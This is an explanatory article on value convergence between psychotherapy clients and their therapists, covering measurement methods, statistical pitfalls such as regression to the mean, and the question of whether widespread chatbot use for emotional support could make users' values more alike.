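# Value convergence in psychotherapy and the influence of chatbots on users' values

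## Values, psychotherapy and chatbots used for emotional support

Value convergence in psychotherapy occurs when a client's values and the therapist's become more similar over time. Psychologists have looked for it since 1955, when a study reported that patients who improved had moved toward their therapists' moral values. The question of convergence now also arises with chatbots, because many people bring them the kinds of problems that others bring to a therapist.

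The two cases differ most in scale. A full-time therapist sees perhaps a few dozen clients a week, and other therapists hold somewhat different values. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If conversations with chatbots move people's values toward the same point, the values of a whole population could become less varied.

### What a value is

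A value is a general goal or standard that a person considers important across situations, such as security, achievement or honesty. Few people are against achievement or loyalty, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. Researchers therefore mostly study value priorities, meaning the relative importance a person reports giving to different values at a given moment.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives an example that helps to separate values from four things that people easily confuse with them. Nadia gets an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but her partner would rather stay. Her decision involves two of her values, achievement and loyalty to the people close to her. She held both before the offer came, and both will also affect decisions that have nothing to do with jobs.

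An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as Nadia's liking for this offer or her dislike of long-distance relationships. A belief is something she takes to be true, for instance that her partner could find work in the new city within a few months. She might settle that by phoning a few employers, but phoning them won't settle how much achievement ought to count. Psychologists sometimes also class values as beliefs about what is desirable, but the narrower sense of "belief" used here keeps the two apart. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right or wrong, such as Nadia's view that it would be wrong to accept before talking to her partner. Her self-concept is her picture of herself, for example as an ambitious person. If she sees herself as ambitious but wishes she weren't, her self-concept includes ambition but her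 values rank it low.

Beliefs, attitudes and values can change separately. A chatbot that tells Nadia about a hiring boom in the new city may change her beliefs about the city, and therefore her attitude to the offer. She may then accept an offer she would have refused a few days earlier, without any change in her values. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, research on AI influence has mostly measured what people think, say or write about a particular issue.

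The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in a text for the European Social Survey (2023), describes values as the "deeply rooted, abstract motivations" behind attitudes, norms, opinions and actions. A change in values would therefore affect more of a person's views and actions than a change of mind about one job. According to the encyclopedia article *Values* (2015), researchers also speak of the values of a whole society, but seldom of its attitudes.

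A person's overall ranking of values shifts over years, while the priorities active during a particular decision vary with context. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which these momentary priorities best predict the person's choice. A questionnaire given right after a conversation may measure either the overall ranking or the momentary priorities.

### Two instruments for measuring values

The chapter *Psychology and Value* covers three influential psychological theories of value: Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon's, Milton Rokeach's, and Schwartz's. Rokeach's and Schwartz's instruments matter most for the studies of therapists and chatbots.

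Rokeach, an American social psychologist, asked people to rank each of two lists of eighteen values from 1 to 18 by their importance as guiding principles in life. One list contains end states worth living for, such as freedom, family security or a sense of accomplishment. The other contains ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or obedient. The ranks in a list always add up to 171, so moving one value up pushes another down, and nobody can rank every value highly. The ranks do not measure how much more important one value is than another. Nadia might place accomplishment just ahead of family security whether she found the choice difficult or easy.

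Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, and people tend to endorse them together. Values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz (2022) gives the examples of power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and of tradition and hedonism. His original theory had ten values and the refined version has nineteen, which fall into four higher-order groups.

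| Higher-order group | Main values in it | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement | Social |

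The last column separates values with a personal focus, which govern how people pursue their own interests, from values with a social focus, which govern how they relate to others. Nadia's dilemma is between achievement, which has a personal focus, and benevolence, which has a social focus and includes being dependable to those close to her. The boundaries between groups are not sharp. Hedonism, for example, has something in common with self-enhancement.

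The nineteen values are measured with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much the person described resembles them. Each portrait describes what someone finds important, so respondents don't have to rate "achievement" or "tradition" by name. Researchers then usually subtract each respondent's average over all 57 answers from their average for each value. If Nadia's answers average 4.2 overall and 5.0 for achievement, her achievement score is +0.8. If her brother's average 5.3 overall and also 5.0 for achievement, his score is −0.3. Their raw achievement averages match, but achievement ranks above average among her values and below average among his. Both instruments record what people report about themselves, which may differ from what they do.

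### Therapists, chatbots and companion apps

In psychotherapy, a client talks with a trained professional, usually for a little under an hour a week, over weeks to years. The therapist's methods depend on the school. A cognitive behavioural therapist examines the client's habitual thoughts and sets exercises between sessions; a psychodynamic therapist looks for patterns that go back to earlier relationships; a person-centred therapist mostly listens and reflects back what the client has expressed. In every school, the client discloses things that few others know, and the therapist repeatedly chooses which of them to discuss further. Clients come for relief from distress or help with a problem, seldom for new values, but any long conversation about a failing marriage or a lost faith will touch on values.

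A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, runs on a large language model, a program that composes text from patterns in a huge body of writing. Its developer then trains the model further to answer in a preferred way. People use the same product for help with spreadsheets, recipes and family quarrels, and no clinician takes part in the conversation. Some chatbots also adapt to individual users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that draw on a memory of earlier conversations or on facts that users enter about themselves.

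A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, presents a similar model as a character with a name and personality, and offers the user an ongoing relationship with it. The distinction is not sharp, because people also make companions out of general-purpose chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 19 per cent had given their chatbot a name, and 28 per cent had told it how to treat them. In the previous six months, 83 per cent had used ChatGPT and 8 per cent had used Character.AI.

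### How many people use chatbots for support

The best estimates for the United States come from the Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026, whose 5,119 respondents represent all adults, including those who don't use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Only 4 per cent used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

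Other surveys have found higher rates, and much of the difference comes from who was counted and what they were asked. In the American Psychological Association's survey of July and August 2026, 47 per cent of AI users had used it in a role comparable to a mental health professional, and one in ten relied on it for advice more than on friends and family (Keating, 2026, *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI*). Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI used it for mental health support, rising to almost half among users in severe psychological distress. Both figures leave out people who do not use AI. If half of adults use it, 47 per cent of users is a little under a quarter of all adults, and a third of users is about a sixth.

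The Elon survey put 27 per cent of adult internet users in its companion group, which included people who used AI only to amuse themselves. Half of the group, or 13 to 14 per cent of adult internet users, agreed that they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, which is close to Pew's figure. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a much higher figure from a December 2025 survey of 507 people for George Mason University, in which 53.6 per cent used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. No other estimate for adults in general is close to that. A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a quarter of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, depending on what counts as support.

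Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing fast. The RAND Corporation found that 19.2 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 per cent a year earlier, and that most did so without telling anyone (The Washington Times, 2026). Figures from outside the United States are scarcer. In South Korea, a recruitment site surveyed 1,110 young job seekers in August 2026 and found that 70 per cent had confided worries to an AI. Of those, 76 per cent had acted on its advice. When asked where they turn first with a problem, 26 per cent of respondents named AI and 4 per cent named a professional counsellor, according to 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*. Users of a recruitment site are not a representative sample of the country.

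Surveys are less precise about how often people use chatbots for emotional support. In Elon's companion group, 36 per cent used a chatbot daily and another 37 per cent a few times a week, but these figures cover use for any purpose. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, which apparently describes the earlier RAND survey, reports that 65.5 per cent of the young people who consulted AI for emotional support did so at least monthly. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35 per cent of US adults had tried a companion app and 8 per cent called themselves frequent users. Probably only a minority of those who seek support from chatbots do so weekly, the usual frequency of therapy.

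Developers can measure messages directly, and emotional topics make up a small share of them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9 per cent of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT concerned relationships and personal reflection. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is nearly 50 million. The small share is compatible with the surveys, which measure the share of people rather than messages. Someone who sends a hundred messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce is counted in Pew's one in ten, even though only about 1 per cent of their messages are about an emotional topic.

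Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a higher share, using a wider definition. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. About 6 per cent of the remaining conversations qualified, some 38,000. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of these, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Nadia's question would count, though she may feel no distress. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

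Requests for guidance may matter as much to a study of values as requests for comfort, because people who ask for guidance are weighing one good thing against another. In Elon's companion group, 39 per cent had used AI to think about their career or education, 31 per cent to deal with major family issues, and 26 per cent to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs.

### The argument in six premises

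The worry that these conversations could make people's values more alike rests on a chain of claims:

1. During psychotherapy, clients' values move toward their therapists' values.
2. The causes of that movement are also present when people use chatbots for support.
3. Chatbots express values of their own, and these have a common direction.
4. Users' values move in that direction.
5. The movement lasts, or builds up over repeated conversations.
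6. The individual changes make people more alike.

The conclusion is that widespread use of chatbots for support would bring about homogenization, a decrease in the spread of values across a population.

The first two premises give a reason, by analogy, to expect users' values to change, but the argument could hold without them because researchers can test premise 4 directly. They can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not, and compare their values afterwards. If such experiments found a clear change, the flaws in the therapy studies would hardly matter.

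Premise 3 has no such substitute. A therapist brings their own values to the conversation. A chatbot might instead express whatever values the user has already shown, a tendency known as mirroring, so different users would hear different values. These conversations could still affect people, perhaps by strengthening their existing priorities, but they would give users no common set of values to converge on.

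The kind of harm or benefit depends on how long the shift lasts. A shift that fades by evening can still change Nadia's decision if she answers the employer that afternoon, and she may live with the result for years. But it would cause no lasting change in her values or the population's.

Premise 6 needs its own evidence, even if all the other premises hold. If every user's score for achievement rose by half a point, the average would rise, but Nadia and her brother would be as far apart as before. People become more alike only if those who start furthest from the chatbot's values move further toward them than those who start close.

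## What value convergence means and how it is measured

Researchers usually test whether clients' values move toward their therapists' by giving client and therapist the same questionnaire at the start and end of treatment and checking whether their answers have become closer. This can happen for several reasons, only some of which involve the therapist's influence.

### Similarity, convergence, assimilation and conversion

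Value similarity is how close two people's values are at one moment. A client and a therapist may both put family first on the day they meet, before either could have influenced the other. Lupini's *Counselor-Client Value Similarity and Dissimilarity, the Working Alliance* related the match between counsellors' and clients' values to how well they worked together, which is a separate question from whether anyone's values changed.

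Value convergence is a decrease over time in the distance between the client's and therapist's values, so detecting it takes at least two measurements. The term applies whatever the cause. Value assimilation is the narrower term for convergence that happens because the client takes on the therapist's values.

Tjeltveit (2016), in *Value conversion and moral (and spiritual?) transformations*, returned to another term, "value conversion", which dates from debates about the ethics of therapy in the 1980s. In conversion, the client gives up earlier values for the therapist's, while the therapist's values stay the same. If each adopts something of the other's outlook, the client has assimilated some of the therapist's values but has not converted.

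Some authors also use the term "conversion" for a therapist's attempt to change a client's values. *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* analyses the "Gloria films", in which one client talks to three famous therapists, and argues that conversion is an integral part of therapy. It finds less evidence that the conversions succeed. A transcript can show a therapist steering a client, but finding out whether the client's values changed requires measuring them.

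### The distance formula

Suppose Nadia takes her dilemma about the job offer to a counsellor, and both of them complete Schwartz's questionnaire. Three of the nineteen values are enough to show how to calculate the distance between their scores. At intake, Nadia scores +0.8 for achievement, +0.2 for benevolence and −0.4 for security. The counsellor scores +0.2, +1.0 and −0.4. They differ by 0.6 on achievement, by 0.8 on benevolence and not at all on security. Squaring these differences, adding them up and taking the square root gives a distance of 1.0.

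For any number of values, where *c* is the client's score on a value and *t* is the therapist's:

D = √[(c₁ − t₁)² + (c₂ − t₂)² + … + (cₖ − tₖ)²]

Convergence = D at intake − D at the end

If Nadia finishes at +0.5 for achievement and +0.6 for benevolence, and nothing else has changed, the distance and the convergence are both 0.5. A negative convergence would mean that the two had moved apart. *Patient Therapist Identification in Relation to Both Patient and Therapist Variables* (Melnick, 1970) used this distance, known as the D-statistic, to compare patients' ratings of themselves with their ratings of their therapists.

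With Rokeach's rankings, the distance and the rank correlation can each be calculated from the other. For a list of eighteen values, the correlation equals 1 − D²/969, where D is the distance. It ranges from +1 for identical rankings (D² = 0) to −1 for exactly reversed rankings (D² = 1,938).

Researchers have to calculate the distance for each pair before averaging, because the average client can resemble the average therapist even when individual clients do not resemble their own therapists. In *Therapeutic Alliance*, a study of adolescents in therapy, patients and therapists rated the quality of their working relationship four times over a year. The two groups' average ratings never differed significantly, but patients' ratings correlated only weakly with those of their own therapists (0.09 to 0.24).

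### Different histories behind the same score

In this example, the client and therapist are scored on a single value, security, on a scale from 0 to 100. At intake the client scores 70 and the therapist 45, a gap of 25 points. By the end of treatment the measured gap is 15 points, so the formula gives a convergence of 10 points in every row of this table.

| What happened | Client's reported score | Therapist's score | Convergence | Assimilation | Conversion |
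|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client takes on the therapist's priorities | 70 → 60 | 45 → 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each influences the other | 70 → 65 | 45 → 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The client recovers and returns to an earlier score | 70 → 60 | 45 → 45 | Yes | No | No |
| The therapist moves toward the client | 70 → 70 | 45 → 55 | Yes | No | No |
| The client learns what the therapist likes to hear | 70 → 60 | 45 → 45 | Only in the answers | No | No |

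Someone with an anxiety disorder may rate security far higher than she did before she fell ill. When she recovers, her score returns to its earlier level, which happens to be closer to her therapist's. The therapy may well have caused the recovery, but she has returned to her own earlier values. Researchers would need a score from before the illness to recognise this case, and an intake questionnaire cannot provide one.

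Distress may also partly explain why clients and therapists are so far apart at intake. In Melnick's study of 18 clients at a university counselling centre, those who saw themselves as less like their therapist before treatment tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.66) and less accepting of themselves (0.73). The similarity ratings were of personality, but distress could affect answers about values in the same way.

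Researchers can detect a therapist's movement only if they measure the therapist more than once. In *Patient–Therapist Congruence and Incongruence of Process Expectations During Psychotherapy*, Tzur Bitan, Ben David and colleagues asked 75 patients what they expected to happen in therapy, at the start and again after three months, but asked the 17 therapists only once, before treatment began. This design can show that patients moved toward their therapists' original position, but it would miss any movement by the therapists. Sometimes the therapist should move toward the patient. *Association Between Therapist Attunement to Patient Outcome Expectation and Worry Reduction*, for example, uses "convergence" to mean that therapists become more accurate over time about how much their patients expect to improve.

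A client may report different values to please her therapist even though her values haven't changed. For example, if she notices that the therapist responds warmly to talk of independence, she may say in sessions and on the questionnaire that she cares less about security, but still put it first at home. She has less reason to adjust her answers if the therapist will never see the questionnaire. Measuring her values some months after treatment is better still, because she no longer has a therapist to please.

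When patients rate both themselves and their counsellors on the same scales, the gap can also shrink simply because they come to see the counsellor differently. To check for this in a study that used such ratings, Melnick recalculated the change using only each patient's final self-rating, so that only a changed view of the counsellor could alter the distance. This recalculated change correlated at 0.61 with the ordinary measure. A good part of the apparent movement toward the counsellor was therefore a change in how patients saw the counsellor.

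Measures of improvement can also mislead, because a therapist may rate a client as improved merely for becoming more agreeable. In *The Effects of Counselor-Client Convergence and Similarity of Values and Religious Beliefs*, Martinez measured the religious values of 30 clients and their 16 counsellors before and after five to eight sessions. Convergence was associated with the counsellors' ratings of improvement, but not with the clients' own ratings. The counsellors may have noticed progress that their clients missed, or they may have mistaken agreement for progress. Ratings by someone who knew neither person's values would help to distinguish these explanations.

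### Problems with difference scores

Even if clients answer honestly and the therapist's values don't change, convergence is hard to measure precisely because every questionnaire score contains some error. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what is stable about a person, but the errors in both scores remain. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest comes from chance, mood or carelessness. If clients' scores at intake and at the end of therapy correlate at 0.5 and have the same spread, the reliability of the measured change is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, so 60 per cent of the variation in measured change is error.

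Error also makes two people look further apart than they are, because distances can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a client and therapist really differ by 3 points, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 4, the typical measured distance (the root mean square) is 5. A client who answers more carefully the second time will therefore seem to have moved closer to the therapist.

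A correlation between convergence and improvement is also hard to interpret. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019) describe a common type of hypothesis in psychology, in which the match between two things predicts a third. The match can seem to matter when only one of the two things does. For example, a client whose anxiety lifts may rate security 10 points lower than before, which also moves her 10 points closer to a therapist who rates it 45. Across many such clients, convergence would correlate with improvement even if the therapists' values had no effect on anyone. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the client's own change predicts improvement just as well without the therapist's score.

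In Melnick's study of 18 patients, those whose self-ratings moved toward their ratings of the therapist also tended to become less anxious, with a correlation of 0.44. Controlling for how much patients came to think better of themselves reduced the correlation to 0.23, and controlling instead for the initial distance between the two sets of ratings reduced it to 0.30. With so few patients, neither of these lower correlations is distinguishable from zero. The link between convergence and reduced dependency needs held up better after these corrections.

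### Regression to the mean

The initial distance matters because extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. This effect, called regression to the mean, can produce convergence without any influence.

Suppose the average score for security in the population is 50 and the reliability of the questionnaire is 0.7. A study recruits clients whose scores are high, averaging 70. Some of them really do value security that much. Others would normally score lower, but answered on a bad day or read a question differently. Few people in the group have errors in the opposite direction, because those errors would have lowered their scores and kept many of them out of the study. On a second occasion the errors are as likely to be negative as positive, and the average falls:

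Expected retest score = 50 + 0.7 × (70 − 50) = 64

The gap to a therapist who scores 45 has shrunk from 25 points to 19, so the formula gives a convergence of 6 points, even though no one's values have changed and no one has had therapy.

Regression to the mean can look like convergence or divergence, depending on the therapist's score. The clients' scores fall from 70 to 64, toward the population average of 50, which narrows the gap with a therapist at 45. The same fall would widen the gap with a therapist at 80 from 10 points to 16. Regression therefore looks like convergence whenever therapists' values are more ordinary than those their clients report at intake, which is likely if people seek help at a time of crisis.

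The calculation also depends on why the clients scored 70. If people who seek therapy have a stable average of 70, and the study did not select them for high scores, their average will stay at 70. Individual clients' scores will still regress, but toward 70.

Kelly and Price (2005) recount a famous case of this error in economics. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), Secrist concluded that all companies were converging toward mediocrity. Hotelling pointed out the mistake the same year, but other prominent economists have made it since.

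Regression to the mean grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a group they selected by its first score (*Regression to the mean*, 2005). Researchers make a similar selection when they separately analyze clients whose values began far from their therapists'. Distances between clients and therapists also regress, so the pairs furthest apart at intake will tend to be closer at the end. Melnick found that patients who began less similar to their therapists moved more toward them, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.59 on two measures. Melnick suspected regression to the mean, although these patients also had more room to move.

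Subtracting the expected regression is risky because the result depends heavily on the reliability of the measure. Suppose the clients' average falls from 70 to 60. Regression accounts for all 10 points if the reliability is 0.5, 6 points if it is 0.7, and 2 points if it is 0.9. A safer method is to measure clients twice before treatment, select them by the first score, and count change from the second. With a reliability of 0.7, the second score would already average about 64, and any further fall would need another explanation.

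### Re-paired therapists and untreated control groups

Researchers can compare each client's convergence toward their own therapist with the same client's convergence toward other therapists in the study. A client who drifts back toward the average becomes more like most therapists, but one who takes on a particular therapist's values should become more like that therapist than like the others. The difference between the two results is therefore the convergence specific to the client's own therapist.

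A client might start therapy with a score of 50 on a values scale, when their therapist scores 70 and another therapist scores 30. If the client scores 55 at the end, the gap with their own therapist has shrunk from 20 to 15, and the gap with the other therapist has grown from 20 to 25. Recovery or regression to the mean might explain one such client, but neither would make clients in general move toward whichever therapist they happened to see.

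The comparison cannot detect a therapist's influence when all the therapists share the same values. If every therapist at the clinic scores about 45, a client who falls from 70 to 60 moves 10 points closer to each of them. The difference between the real and re-paired results is then zero, even if the client's own therapist caused the whole change.

Melnick raised this objection to Farson's 1961 study, in which clients and therapists sorted 100 statements by how well each described them. By the end of therapy, clients resembled therapists more than before, but they did not resemble their own therapist more than the other therapists. Many of the statements were about being well adjusted, so improvement alone could have brought clients closer to therapists in general. But Farson's therapists were client-centred, and other research had found that client-centred therapists sort statements in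 very similar ways. In Melnick's view, subtracting clients' resemblance to the other therapists had removed everything the therapists had in common and left only their individual differences. The study's negative result therefore does not show that the therapists had no influence.

The problem is worse for chatbots. If everyone in a study talks to the same chatbot, re-pairing gives each user the same partner, so the difference between the real and re-paired pairs is always zero. Using several chatbots would help only if they expressed different values.

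Researchers can account for regression to the mean by using a control group of people who don't have therapy or use the chatbot but answer the questionnaire at the same times. They should assign people to the groups at random so that both groups start with similar scores and regress by similar amounts. If the users' gap falls from 25 to 15 points while the control group's falls from 25 to 19, the estimated effect is 4 points (10 − 6). This method doesn't require estimating the questionnaire's reliability or assuming a population average.

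A control group shows that therapy caused a change in values, but not how. Clients might simply return to their earlier values once therapy relieves their anxiety. With chatbots, researchers can test this explanation by instructing the same model to express different values to different users. If users who talk to a version that favours security then score higher on security than users who talk to one that favours independence, recovery is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups had the same chance to recover. However, users might still be reporting what they think the chatbot or the experimenter would like to hear.

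### Measuring both people repeatedly

Two measurements show only the start and end of a change, and more elaborate statistics do not make up for this. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) points out that latent change score models, a popular way of estimating change in psychology, are still vulnerable to regression to the mean when they have only two measurements. Newer therapy studies use dyadic models, which treat client and therapist as a pair and draw on repeated measurements of both.

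One type, the actor-partner model, relates each person's score to their own previous score and to their partner's. For the client it looks like this:

Client's next score = a + b × client's last score + p × therapist's last score

Here *b* is how strongly the client's score carries over, and *p* is how strongly the client's next score depends on the therapist's last one. With *a* at 15, *b* at 0.7 and *p* at zero, a client at 70 has an expected next score of 64, as in the example of regression to the mean. Assimilation should produce a positive *p* in the client's equation. A matching equation for the therapist shows whether the therapist follows the client. Constantino, Aviram and Coyne used a model of this type in *Dyadic, Longitudinal Associations Among Outcome Expectation and Alliance, and Their Indirect Effects* because most earlier work on patients' expectations had measured only one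 partner, at single points in time.

Studies of chatbots still need a control group when they use this model. If every user talks to a chatbot that always expresses a score of 45, the last term is the same number for everybody, and no amount of data can separate it from *a*.

A second type of model tracks the gap between patient and therapist over time. It estimates a trend for each pair, then tests whether the gap narrows on average and whether pairs whose gaps narrow faster have better outcomes. *Patient-Therapist Expectancy Convergence and Outcome in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* (Gaines, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) used this approach with 154 pairs in ordinary clinical practice. The study measured expectations, not values. Patients and therapists repeatedly rated how much they expected the patient to improve, and the researchers predicted that the ratings would converge and that convergence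 would be associated with better outcomes.

The data supported neither prediction. The estimated trend was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no trend. The estimated link between convergence and outcome was 2.37, but its standard error was 10.28, so the data don't show whether convergence went with better or worse results. The patient's own expectation early in treatment did predict a better outcome, regardless of what the therapist expected.

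Patients and therapists can converge on things other than values. In earlier research cited by Gaines and colleagues, they came to agree more about the quality of their working relationship. Coyne, Constantino and colleagues found that when this happened early in treatment, patients' worry and distress fell more afterwards. Because the convergence came first, the later improvement can't have caused it. Studies that measure both only at the end can't rule this out. But neither result is a good guide to whether values converge, because views of a relationship change as two people get to know each other, while values are supposed to be stable across situations.

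## What studies of clients and therapists found

The first evidence of value convergence came from a study of twelve patients by David Rosenthal, an American psychologist. He tested their values at the start and end of treatment and compared them with their therapists' values. In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), he reported that patients who improved had moved toward their therapists on moral values concerning sex, aggression and authority, while those who did not improve had moved away.

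Rosenthal also used the Allport-Vernon-Lindzey Study of Values, a questionnaire about how much people care about six broad areas of life, such as religion, art and the pursuit of knowledge. Its scores showed no such pattern.

Rosenthal found that patients who improved differed from those who didn't in how far they moved toward their therapists' values. Later authors often cite this study as evidence that clients take on their therapists' values, but it does not show that patients in general did so. Suppose six patients improve and end up 5 points closer to their therapists, while six others fail to improve and end up 5 points further away. Improvement and convergence would be perfectly correlated, but the average convergence would be zero.

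The sample was also very small. With only twelve patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 before researchers can distinguish it from zero, so they could have detected only a strong link. When a small study does find a strong link, larger studies usually find a weaker one.

### Attempts to repeat the result in the 1960s

Harold Pepinsky and Thomas Karst named the phenomenon in *Convergence* (1964). They used the term for any measurable shift in a client's behaviour toward the therapist's, including ways of talking and thinking as well as values. Researchers have since measured so many different things under this name that their results are hard to combine.

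Wicker (1987), in *Effects of Counselor Religious Values on the Client's Perception of the Counselor*, describes several attempts to repeat Rosenthal's finding. Petoney repeated it in 1966 with client-centred therapists, who try to follow the client's lead. In Farson's 1961 study, clients came to resemble therapists in general rather than their own therapist. But according to Wicker, clients in that study resembled their own therapist more when the therapist was less well adjusted and less competent. If so, convergence is a doubtful sign of good treatment.

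Nawas and Landfield (1963) reported a result that pointed the other way. They studied personal constructs, the contrasts that people use to make sense of themselves and others, such as "warm or cold" or "pushover or fighter". By the end of therapy, the most improved patients tended to rely more on their own constructs, while the less improved patients tended to adopt their therapist's. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. But in 1964 the same researchers reported that improved clients' descriptions of themselves, in their own terms, had moved closer to the therapist's ideal. A client might come to stand up for herself more, as her therapist hoped, but still think of it as "not being a pushover" rather than "assertiveness". A questionnaire about her goals would then show convergence that a questionnaire about her constructs would not.

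Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer (1967) compared psychoanalytically oriented therapists with their patients on two questionnaires, one about vocational interests and one about ways to live. According to Shotland's summary in *Client Attrition During Psychotherapy as It Relates to the Value Structure* (1969), therapists' values were closer to those of their own patients than to those of patients the researchers paired with them at random. Patients whom therapists rated "most improved" were also closer in values to their therapists than those rated "least improved".

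The therapists in this study had differing values, so the comparison with random pairs is informative. But the study measured similarity and does not show that anyone's values had changed. Patients and therapists may have shared values from the start, and patients who clashed with their therapist may have left before the study began.

Bondy (1969), in *Completed Psychotherapies*, found no relation between how often therapists expressed two values, being responsible and being trustful, and how much their clients improved. Such a relation might be expected if therapists help clients by conveying values. Bondy took twelve five-minute segments from the recordings of each of 35 completed therapies at a university counselling centre. Trained raters scored every therapist statement in these segments for the two values and agreed closely with one another (0.95 and 0.88). Bondy measured improvement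 by the change in clients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality and symptom questionnaire.

This null result is limited because Bondy chose only two of many values and did not test whether the clients' own values had changed. An earlier comparison by Bondy suggests another reason why such studies may find little. Students who came to a university counselling centre already ranked Rokeach's end states, such as freedom and wisdom, in much the same order as the counsellors did, which left little room for convergence.

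### Therapy as persuasion

In the 1970s the American psychologist Larry Beutler began to study therapy as a form of persuasion. Speakers are usually more persuasive when listeners find them credible, and the same might be true of therapists. Beutler (1975, *Attitude similarity and therapist credibility as predictors of attitude change and improvement*) examined this with 97 psychiatric patients and their 6 therapists, using a questionnaire called the Situational Appraisal Inventory. Therapists had more influence on patients whose attitudes initially differed more from their own, regardless of how credible the patients found them.

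As with Melnick's patients, regression to the mean and the extra room to move could explain some of this pattern. The study also had only six therapists for 97 patients, about sixteen each, so a single persuasive therapist with unusual views could have produced much of the result. It also measured attitudes, which are easier to change than values.

Beutler, Pollack and Jobe (1978) came closer to Rosenthal's question. According to Wicker, they found that clients who adopted more of their therapist's values also rated themselves as more improved. Because the clients made these ratings, the result can't be explained by therapists mistaking agreement for progress. Clients might still make a similar mistake, since someone who has come to share the therapist's idea of a good life will also use it to judge how well things are going.

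In 1983 Beutler and colleagues studied how persuadable clients were and how similar their values were to their therapists'. Persuadability could explain a correlation between convergence and improvement even if neither causes the other. An easily persuaded client may adopt the therapist's values and also believe the therapist's assurance that she is getting better. To rule this out, researchers need to compare clients who are equally persuadable.

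Two other studies are standard references. Arizmendi and colleagues (1985), from the same group, compared individual values and found that improvement was associated with agreement on some and disagreement on others. Kelly and Strupp (1992) used Rokeach's survey and found the best outcomes in pairs whose values were moderately similar. The thesis *Therapists' personal sexual values and their values for clients* cites both studies and the one from 1983 for its claim that therapists' values often change those of their clients. This claim is stronger than studies of this kind can support, because similarity can be linked to outcome without any change in values.

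Three reviews, by Beutler (1981), Kelly (1990), and Beutler and Bergan (1991), concluded that clients' values often converge with their therapist's, and that clients who begin with values unlike their therapist's may both converge more and improve more. The reviews are not independent, because they drew on many of the same small studies, several of which Beutler had led. "Often" also refers to the number of positive findings, which doesn't show how far clients' values moved.

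### Similar values, early departures and outcomes

Clients whose values differ most from their therapist's may not stay long enough for those values to converge. Shotland gave 37 students at a university counselling centre an early version of Rokeach's survey after their first interview, asking them to rank two lists of twelve values. Fifteen never returned, ten stopped after two to five visits, and twelve came six to eighteen times. Students were more likely to leave early when their values differed from those of the therapist or interviewer.

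The measurements were rough. When people repeated the ranking after three weeks, their two sets of answers correlated at only 0.65, and the therapists ranked their own values months later, after all the therapy had ended. But a larger study, *Client and Therapist Values in Relation to Drop-Out* (Vervaeke, 1997), had a similar result. It examined 78 client-therapist pairs and scored similarity and dissimilarity separately, because two people can agree on most things and still clash badly over one or two. Dissimilarity was associated with early drop-out but similarity made no difference, which suggests that a few sharp conflicts lead clients to leave even when they share many values with their therapist.

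Early departures can make clients and therapists look as if they had converged. Suppose five clients' values differ from their therapists' by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, an average of 6. If the two clients who differ most leave after a session or two, the average difference among the rest is 4, although nobody's values have changed. A study that measures people only late in treatment would then find clients unusually close to their own therapists, as Welkowitz and colleagues did. Bondy's comparison of students and counsellors fits this explanation. For ways of behaving, such as being honest or polite, the rankings of students who stayed for three or more hours correlated with the counsellors', while those of students who left sooner did not.

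Researchers can avoid this error by following the same pairs of clients and therapists from start to finish and reporting on the clients who left. Even then, the results apply only to clients who found their therapist's values tolerable.

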